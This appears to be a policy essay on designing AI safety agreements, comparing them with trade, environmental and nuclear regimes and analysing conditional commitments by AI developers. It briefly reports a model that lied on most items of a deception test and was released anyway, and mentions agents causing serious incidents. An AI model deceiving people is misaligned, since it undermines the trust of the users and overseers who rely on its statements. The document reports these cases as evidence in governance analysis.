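Ministers discussed the agreement again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. India maintained that investment was not a trade issue under the WTO's founding treaty, and warned against using plurilateral agreements to sideline unfinished negotiations among all members (*WTO ministerial conference sets course for further discussions ahead*, The Hans India, relaying the WTO's account). *Death knell for multilateralism*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, defended India's veto as protection for weaker countries,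 which could lose influence if coalitions made the rules. That worry is reasonable if non-signers later come under pressure to join on terms they did not help write, but it is harder to reconcile with the agreement's participants, which include 94 developing economies.

The conference ended without a ministerial declaration or an agreed plan for reform, as Nandi (2026) reported in *WTO's MC14 concludes without declaration as countries 'ran out of time'*. Members also failed to renew a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on digital transmissions, such as downloads and streamed films. The United States wanted a long extension and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). The ban was a single existing measure, so neither the single undertaking nor the veto on plurilateral agreements explains the failure to renew it.

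The signatories of a separate pact on electronic commerce have also been unable to add it to the WTO's rules. They have made interim arrangements, which Singapore and China defended in July. The United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the pact's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

India may be softening its position. In September it proposed principles for developing safeguards that would apply before the WTO incorporated any plurilateral agreement. Experts disagreed about whether this was a real concession or an attempt to look more cooperative (Trade β Blog, 2026, *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals*). Members would still have to negotiate the actual safeguards, possibly as part of a larger reform package. In October the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial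 conferences, met for two days but made no concrete decision on reform (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

Even some participants in the investment agreement seem unsure about the principle. Of the 64 members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, 40 have joined the agreement. Yet in October the group submitted a paper that focused on limiting the damage plurilateral agreements might do and repeated India's argument that these agreements must stay within the WTO's mandate.

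The market access that once drew countries into the WTO has become less secure. By mid-2026, import restrictions that members had introduced since 2009 and still had in place covered 21.3 per cent of world imports, the highest share since monitoring began, according to WAM's *New trade-restrictive measures surge but WTO members step up trade facilitation efforts* (2026). Exclusion is a weaker threat if membership no longer protects a country's exports. The 131 participants in the investment agreement nevertheless keep asking to bring it into the WTO, so they presumably still see value in membership.

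## Whether an all-or-nothing rule would work for AI safety agreements

WTO members accepted nearly every agreement as a single package because the largest traders could shut out any country that refused. An AI agreement with the same all-or-nothing rule would need something of similar value to withhold from outsiders.

### How much membership must be worth

Suppose the agreement in the five-developer example now requires signatories to carry out both provisions, and someone can enforce this. The other four firms' conduct stays fixed, so the fifth firm gets the same benefit from their work whether or not it joins. Carrying out provision A leaves the firm 2.5 worse off, and carrying out provision B leaves it 0.5 better off. If the members-only benefit, including any gain in reputation, is worth *M*, joining yields *M* − 2. Staying out and doing B alone yields 0.5, so the firm joins only if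 *M* exceeds 2.5.

The reputation gain of 1.5 is not enough to make signing worthwhile, so none of the five firms signs. The public loses no safety work, because none of the firms did A under the original terms either.

A safety-minded firm that loses only 0.8 on A would still join, as in the earlier example of partial signing. The list of signatories would then be very short, but customers could at least rely on it.

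Some members-only benefits also grow with membership. Suppose each member shares security findings worth 0.4 to every other member, on top of the reputation gain. Membership is then worth 2.3 to a firm that joins two others, which is too little, and 2.7 to a firm that joins three. Five members would all stay, but no firm wants to be among the first to join. A minimum-participation clause would remove the risk of joining early.

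### What an AI agreement could withhold

The Hindustan Times account of the White House Accord describes no benefit reserved for signatories, who get publicity and perhaps some goodwill from the administration. An agreement with a stricter membership rule would have to offer more.

The EU already offers legal certainty to companies that sign its Code of Practice. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently, according to the European Commission. Officials can easily deny both to a company that doesn't sign, but that company faces only the extra expense and uncertainty of proving its compliance another way, which Meta evidently preferred to signing. Legal certainty also depends on having a law to comply with, and the Accord has none behind it, although Congress could create a similar benefit by giving signatories some protection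 from lawsuits.

A government can also refuse to buy from outsiders, as signatories of the WTO's procurement agreement may do. Such a refusal would matter a great deal to a company that sells to ministries and armed forces, but hardly at all to one that sells chatbots to students. A government with few capable suppliers may hesitate to exclude the best of them, and a company that expects an exception has little reason to join.

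AI developers already keep one benefit, shared threat information, partly to themselves. All members of the Frontier Model Forum have joined its exchange of warnings about flaws and threats. The exchange also covers AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Forum's executive director testified at a hearing in June that the Forum publishes some of what it knows and keeps a private channel for members (Meserole, 2026).

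Joining the Frontier Model Forum is close to all-or-nothing. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside evaluations and other safety research, and have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years. The terms require a review process, but the company still decides when a model is too dangerous to release.

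The terms also exclude careful developers that are too far behind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on some test and the current leader scores 90, a developer whose new model scores 65 qualifies, but one whose model scores 55 does not, however safe that model is.

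*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details about how the exchange works are public, so it is hard to tell what it is worth to members. Withholding the information from outsiders can also defeat the purpose of the agreement. If members keep a method for breaking safeguards to themselves, outsiders' chatbots remain vulnerable and an attacker can use one of those. Blomquist and colleagues write that treating AI safety as a global public good would mean making safety knowledge available to everyone, including those who hadn't contributed.

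An agreement could send urgent warnings to all developers and reserve less critical help for members. For example, members could test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot. But the more the agreement shares with outsiders, the less developers gain by joining.

Insurance rewards careful conduct more than membership. Insurers can charge outsiders more or refuse to cover them, but a careful outsider is a good customer, and some insurer will probably offer it a fair price. Rewarding careful conduct may be better for safety, but it doesn't help to recruit signatories. Insurance also has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the damage it causes.

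Computing power is the strongest candidate for a benefit to withhold from countries that don't comply, because training a frontier model requires a huge number of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not satisfied an international inspection agency. The United States has restricted exports of such chips since October 2022, so some of the necessary export controls already exist.

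The same threat is harder to use between companies. Nvidia signed the Accord and could in theory refuse to supply companies that didn't, but it would lose sales, and competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate to shut out a competitor. The threat would also be weaker against Google, which designs its own AI chips. A government could impose the restriction instead, but if companies had to sign the agreement to buy chips, it would no longer really be voluntary.

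*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a gentler arrangement, in which a regulator pairs developers that want to share computing power, data or research results. The regulator charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers would join because sharing is profitable, but sharing computing power and research could also speed up the race. The proposal works only if the money improves safety faster than it improves the models' abilities, and safety research sometimes improves both.

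Access to restricted models could be valuable too, and a developer can deny it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, before adding another 150 organisations in June. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software needs such access more than a rival developer with a similar model does, so this benefit would attract companies that use AI more than those that develop it.

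Nobody has measured what any of these benefits is worth to a developer. Computing power is probably the only one that would by itself outweigh the burden of a costly safety provision, though several smaller benefits might do so together.

### Many members or demanding rules

If too few companies find membership worthwhile, the organisers can make the package less demanding. More companies will then join, but each will do less. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that international agreements face this trade-off between breadth and depth, and that agreements which start with few members tend to become deeper.

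*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) uses the example of eleven countries that pollute a shared body of water. The countries are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, and members vote on a single limit for all. If all eleven join, they choose the sixth country's preferred limit. If only the five that want the least pollution join, they choose the third country's, which is stricter.

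A looser limit that covers every country can reduce pollution more than a stricter limit that covers only a few. Suppose that of 11 countries, the first prefers to emit 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 11, for a total of 66. A limit of 6 for everyone would reduce the total to 51, provided the cleaner countries did not pollute more than before. A limit of 3 for the five cleanest would reduce it only to 63, because the other six would not cut their emissions. But the larger reduction depends on the dirtiest country accepting a cut from 11 to 6, and Gilligan points out that an outvoted country can refuse to sign.

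His main reply is that the trade-off comes from giving every member the same duty. In his own model, one country proposes which others to invite and a separate limit for each. If any invited country refuses, another proposal follows. A reluctant country can then accept a mild limit without weakening the limits on others, so the others gain nothing by excluding it.

The example of the five developers illustrates both sides of the dispute. Suppose one developer is safety-minded and loses 0.8 on A, while the other four each lose 2.5. Suppose also that a developer can do half of A for half the cost and half the benefit.

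| Duty under the agreement | Value of membership | Signatories | Total amount of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A for every member | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of A for every member | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| All of A for the safety-minded firm, half for the others | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| All of A for every member | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If membership is worth only 1.5, giving firms different duties produces more safety work than any common duty. But the safety-minded firm would rather do half, so it has a reason to hide how much it cares about safety. A more valuable membership avoids this problem and produces the most safety work.

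Different duties also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier describe a similar choice for treaties in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single agreement for everyone wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to countries with very different costs. Separate agreements can fit each country, but they take much more work to make. With six signatories, as in the Accord, that extra work might be manageable.

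A lighter duty is dangerous when the outcome depends on the firm that does the least, as with safeguards against misuse. Gilligan's reply is therefore better suited to provisions where every firm's effort adds to the total, such as funding safety research.

Other researchers doubt that depth is a single quantity that organisers can raise or lower. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that agreements can be deep in several ways, for instance in how specific their obligations are. The trade-off between depth and participation may also change over time. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it affects a group's first trade agreement, when members want different things, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If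 the same is true of AI developers, a modest first agreement need not prevent a stricter one later.

### A compulsory core with optional parts

MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, combines an all-or-nothing rule with some choice. Members must accept its annexes on oil and on liquid chemicals carried in bulk, but may decline those on packaged goods, sewage, garbage and air pollution.

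Few countries would accept even this core at first, and by 1976, three years after governments adopted the treaty, only three had ratified it. In 1978 negotiators postponed the rules on chemicals so that countries could begin with oil, and the treaty took effect in 1983. Member countries also apply the rules in their ports to ships from non-member countries, so a shipowner gains little by registering a tanker in a non-member country.

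An AI agreement could similarly require outside testing and the protection of model weights, and leave the marking of AI-made images optional. But if the compulsory core contained only provisions that companies already follow, like B in the example, it would change nothing.

The Accord's four layers form a common core, but they don't limit how fast a company develops new models. In Gan's race model, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent if each developer devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety while continuing to race. It falls to 4.1 per cent if they also follow a common rule on speed. In that model, much of the danger would remain even if every company accepted the whole package.

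### Trade penalties against outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members banned trade in these gases with countries that stayed out, and later stopped importing some products that contained them. A country outside the agreement therefore lost suppliers and customers. The ban also reduced leakage, because a factory that moved to a non-member could no longer sell to members.

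The treaty took effect in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community, which accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption, according to Gilligan. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply and later received money to help them do so, so members had different duties, as Gilligan recommends. The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from the effects of these concessions and the arrival of affordable substitutes for CFCs.

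A similar ban on outsiders' AI models would work mainly against paid services, especially those sold to large companies that have to obey the law. Customs officers can't stop somebody from downloading an open-weight model the way they can stop a tank of gas at the border.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for climate policy. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He simulated 44 versions of the club with 15 regions of the world, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

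| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% or more achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% or more achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% or more achieves nearly all the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one example with a carbon price of $25, the other high-income countries have joined and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining the club would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. Most of that advantage comes from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, so that part would disappear once every country had joined. But a country that then left would face tariffs from all the others.

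The most demanding climate club can achieve less than a moderate one. At medium tariffs, a target price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price across the world than a target of $50. At the $100 target, so many regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join that the club stayed small, and a small club's tariff did outsiders little harm. AI developers could face the same problem if an ambitious package attracted only one or two of them and the rest could still trade with each other.

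Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used a more detailed trade model and estimated that a climate club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of what a globally optimal carbon price would. Border taxes on the carbon in imports, which do not penalise a country for staying out, would achieve only 3.4 per cent. The threat of exclusion therefore still matters a great deal in the newer model, although Nordhaus's results look somewhat optimistic by comparison. Both sets of results come from simulations, not actual clubs.

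### Why trade is an imperfect model

An AI developer can't shut a rival out of a market as a country can, because the rival can sell to the same customers whether or not it signs the agreement. Governments and suppliers largely control the benefits that matter most to a developer. But if companies refuse an all-or-nothing package, their government can pass a law that binds them without their consent. The WTO's founders lacked this option, because no authority can impose a law on the United States or China.

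Trade concessions are also reciprocal, so a country can retaliate against a single partner that breaks its promise. Gilligan contrasts this with pollution, because a country cannot emit one amount of CFCs towards a friendly neighbour and another towards a hostile one. Most AI safety work is like pollution control. A developer that makes its model harder to misuse protects everybody, including customers of a rival that has broken the agreement. The developer could punish the rival by weakening its own safeguards, but that would endanger the public and probably itself.

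Breaches are easier to detect in trade than in AI safety. An exporter charged an illegal tariff notices it and has a strong reason to complain to its government. If an AI developer skips half of its safety tests, no particular rival can trace a lost sale to the breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on violations that a government tries to hide, and treats detecting them as a separate problem from punishing them. Companies are easier to inspect than hostile governments, but an all-or-nothing rule still makes detection more important, because the benefit of membership gives a company an extra reason to join and cheat.

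### The dispute over excluding countries from AI

The proposals closest to the WTO's rule would exclude countries rather than companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that inspections and restrictions on chips would support each other, because access to chips would give countries a reason to accept inspection. This is the same logic as the calculation above, with access to chips making *M* large enough.

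The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against basing AI governance on exclusion. It criticises the international part of a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but welcomes his view that governments should be able to restrict dangerous systems. The institute argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced economies have written without them, and that democracies lose authority as rule-makers when others cannot take part. If frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that cover only democracies would also leave much of the risk unaddressed.

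The objection is strong against a club that admits countries according to their political system, because a country that can never qualify has no reason to change its conduct. It is weaker against the chips proposal, under which any country that passed inspection would in principle receive chips. But the countries that control the chips would have most of the influence over what counts as passing, much as the largest traders did over the terms of the WTO. An excluded country could also build its own chip industry, and if it succeeded, the members could no longer put pressure on it by withholding chips.

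## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Members of an AI agreement who have little to withhold from outsiders can still refuse to start until others join. A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement binding only once a set number or share of parties have joined. The Information Technology Agreement, for example, took effect only after countries with about 90 per cent of trade in the products it covered had joined. A single firm can also make a conditional commitment without a joint text, by promising to act if its rivals do something comparable.

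### Waiting for the last firm

In the five-developer example, four firms carry out provision A and the fifth stays out because it gains 4 outside the agreement and only 1.5 inside. These figures leave out provision B and the reputation gain. Suppose instead that the agreement binds only if all five sign. If the fifth firm refuses, nobody carries out A and the firm gets 0 instead of 1.5, so it signs. The other firms face the same choice and sign too.

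But the fifth firm may not believe the threat. If it refused, the other four would still gain 0.5 each by doing A without it, so they would have a reason to ignore the clause.

| What the other four do if the fifth refuses | Fifth firm signs | Fifth firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the clause provides | 1.5 | 0 |
| A, despite the clause | 1.5 | 4 |

The fifth firm should refuse if it thinks the other four are more than 37.5 per cent likely to go ahead without it (1.5 divided by 4). If signing also brings the reputation gain of 1.5, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. A real holdout could cite the six companies that signed the White House Accord without waiting for Microsoft or Amazon as evidence that others would go ahead.

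A minimum of four signatories would be more credible, because if only three firms did A, each would lose 0.5. But the fifth firm would then stay out and gain 4, and every firm would prefer to be that firm. Requiring all five to sign is fully credible only if four firms would lose by going ahead without the fifth, which here means that A costs each firm between 4 and 5. The clause is therefore most credible for provisions that barely benefit firms even when all of them take part.

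It also suits risks that depend on the weakest firm, because four firms then gain nothing by going ahead without the fifth.

A minimum-participation clause affects who signs, not what signatories do afterwards, so a firm can still sign and quietly skip A.

### Five firms waiting for each other

Suppose there is no agreement, and each of the five firms announces that it will do A if the other four do. If they all start, each gets 1.5. But if they all wait for the others, each gets 0 and nobody has broken a promise. They need a common starting date, or one firm willing to go first.

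Firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. Suppose each of five firms has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has stopped complying, and that one such mistake makes every firm stop. If the mistakes are independent, the agreement has a 41 per cent chance of collapsing within the year even if nobody cheats. A looser condition, such as complying "if at least three others do", would survive some mistakes but would let one firm free-ride.

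### How Anthropic and OpenAI tie their policies to rivals

Anthropic's old safety policy set capability levels and the protections each one required, and the company promised to pause development if it could not provide them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, contrasts this promise with the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as publishing regular reports on its models' risks, from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

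An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' positions or conduct would trigger a commitment.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
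| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for similar or less effort | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply only to very advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at the point where a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is the probable cause.

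Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careful and at least one is not. Gallagher describes a possible example of such a competitor in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI did this with a highly capable model, Anthropic could reasonably decide that the second situation did not apply, even if every other competitor was careful.

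In the five-developer example, if every firm promises to do A only when all the others do, a single refusal releases the other four, even though each would have gained 0.5 by going ahead. The refusing firm also loses the benefit of their work, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But that reason is weak for a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated and doesn't value its rivals' safety work.

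Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision entirely to the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the opposite condition. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those requirements stand until that happens, whereas Anthropic's strictest promises mostly start only once there is strong evidence that its rivals are behaving well. This difference matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

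Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened their pause pledges too, as the Future of Life Institute reported.

### Does stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

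Anthropic's argument is partly a claim about leakage. It holds only if, when a careful developer gives up work, careless developers take over enough of it. In Gan's race model, the other developers slowed down somewhat instead. Anthropic accepts that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so its argument is a prediction.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, had another objection to it. According to Gallagher, he thought that a promise to stop at a certain level of capability put great pressure on staff to find that a model had not reached it, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The worry is serious because an unconditional promise can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it. But a conditional promise creates a similar temptation, to find that a rival's safety measures are not good enough.

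Critics reply that such clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Gallagher expects a system of self-written rules to "converge on the weakest rules". thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anybody else should make a promise that Anthropic can't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. If a company withdraws a promise that people thought was binding, rivals have less reason to rely on its next one.

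Gallagher also thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but she wants independent standards that bind every company. The conditional version is worse than the old pledge if Anthropic would have kept that pledge under pressure, because the public has then lost a real safeguard. If Anthropic would have dropped the pledge anyway, rivals can at least see from the new version what they would have to do.

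### Moves towards a common pace

In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. The article reports on a lawsuit alleging that the companies' later moves were an illegal agreement between competitors.

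*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but no company can carry out the other two alone.

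OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that independent evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. He set no conditions, but he was responding to a rival and gave no date. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", without committing to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

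Altman's reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so a rival's willingness to copy this step is weak evidence that it would copy a pause.

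OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating an arrangement to test each other's models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. Unlike most safety work, this testing is easy to make conditional, because either company can withdraw access to its models if the other does. But the proposed deal covers only models already on sale, so it would not show either company what the other was training.

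### What the companies did without waiting

Anthropic then went further than its policy required and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei stated no condition about rivals in the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

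Later the same day, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It also said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

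| Promise or step | Depends on rivals? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | No | How far similar access will spread to other companies |
| OpenAI: the same | No | Altman gave no date |
| Anthropic: training delay of at least six weeks | No | Anthropic decides when it is ready |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones | No | Safety research is exempt |
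| OpenAI: publishing a measure of its models' progress | No | Rivals need not publish theirs |
| Anthropic: the strictest parts of its policy | Yes | Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply |
| OpenAI: permission to adjust its requirements | Yes | How far it would adjust them |
| Common limits on speed or ability | Would need agreement | Nearly everything, since these are still proposals |

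Both companies therefore slowed down alone, although both say acting alone puts them at a disadvantage. The pauses were short, and OpenAI's came after its agents had caused serious incidents, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year while others continued.

It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

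The same critic notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or could confirm the new one. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risks, so an invented delay is unlikely, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about the dates. The critic had said that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

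The 14-day wait roughly shows how much restraint Anthropic will accept alone. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The difference is consistent with a fear of falling behind rivals, although Amodei also describes the shorter wait as an experiment.

OpenAI's decision to publish its progress could make conditional promises easier to check. The company will report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It wants to use perplexity and other tests to set thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants common standards so that careful developers do not suffer a competitive disadvantage.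 Rivals would have to measure perplexity on the same text for the figures to be comparable. Even then, the figures would measure the capability of a rival's model but not the adequacy of its safeguards.

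## Audits, penalties and laws behind voluntary agreements

A company that doubts its rivals' promises needs someone to check whether the rivals keep them and someone to penalize those that don't. The auditors in the White House Accord might be able to check, but nobody in the Accord penalizes companies that break their promises.

In the five-developer example, a firm saves 2.5 by skipping provision A. Suppose an inspector catches some of the firms that skip it, and a caught firm loses its reputation gain of 1.5 and pays a fine.

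| Chance of catching a firm that skips A | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 23.5 |

Without a fine, even certain exposure doesn't deter the firm, which loses 1.5 but keeps its gain of 2.5. A regulator that can fine firms but rarely sees what they do would need penalties so large that a court might refuse to uphold them.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

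The American nuclear industry has come closest to solving both problems without relying on a law alone. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's federal regulator, utilities gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all of them. Chemical firms had the same reputational commons after Bhopal.

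INPO sends teams of experienced operators, some on loan from other utilities, to watch crews at work and grade each plant. The results are private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting that discusses the evaluations. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

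Plant operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC's inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. A careless operator is therefore a financial risk to the others, which gives them a reason to inspect it properly.

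The regulator can also close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years with little success. After the shutdown, INPO sent the utility's board a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked there only after the regulator acted.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the policy scholar Joseph Rees judged INPO a success because plants became safer and more reliable and their managers came to share demanding professional standards. He also thought INPO depended on the NRC, since a utility that ignored its peers had to expect intervention from a regulator with enforcement powers.

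It's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear plant operator belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

Some of the conditions would be difficult to reproduce in AI. Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an operator could show its mistakes to a visitor from another utility without losing customers to that utility. AI developers compete for the same customers, and inspectors from a rival would see the methods they most want to hide, so they would probably need independent inspectors. AI developers also don't need a federal licence, so an industry inspectorate would have no equivalent of the NRC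 to turn to when a company ignored it.

### Self-regulation to keep a law away

Firms may also behave better to prevent a new law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out this theory in 2000. People who want a law have to spend money and time campaigning for it. If firms voluntarily do enough of what the law would require, campaigning for the rest is no longer worthwhile.

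Suppose a law would be worth 10 to campaigners and cost them 6 to obtain. Firms can stop the campaign by voluntarily providing 4 of the 10, because the law would then add only 6, no more than it costs to obtain. If campaigning becomes harder and costs 9, firms need to provide only 1. Firms therefore do less when the threat of a law weakens, even though the danger it would address is just as large.

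Maxwell and his colleagues found some evidence in American data on toxic chemicals that the threat of regulation leads firms to cut pollution voluntarily. Firms cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, and the researchers used membership as a measure of that threat. But firms in those places may also have cut releases because more neighbours complained directly to the factory.

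The theory assumes that an industry can act together, but free-riding prevents this. Suppose a law would cost each of the five developers 6, and each firm that does A lowers the chance of that law by 8 percentage points. A firm that does A saves an expected 0.48, so it still loses about 2. If all five did A, each would save an expected 2.4. Reducing the chance of a law is therefore another public good that a firm can leave to its rivals.

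In the United States, the threat of regulation has both fallen and risen. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the theory is right, companies should now do more voluntarily than they did in the spring, when several were loosening their pledges to pause. But the companies blamed competition for those changes, and states were still passing AI laws at the time.

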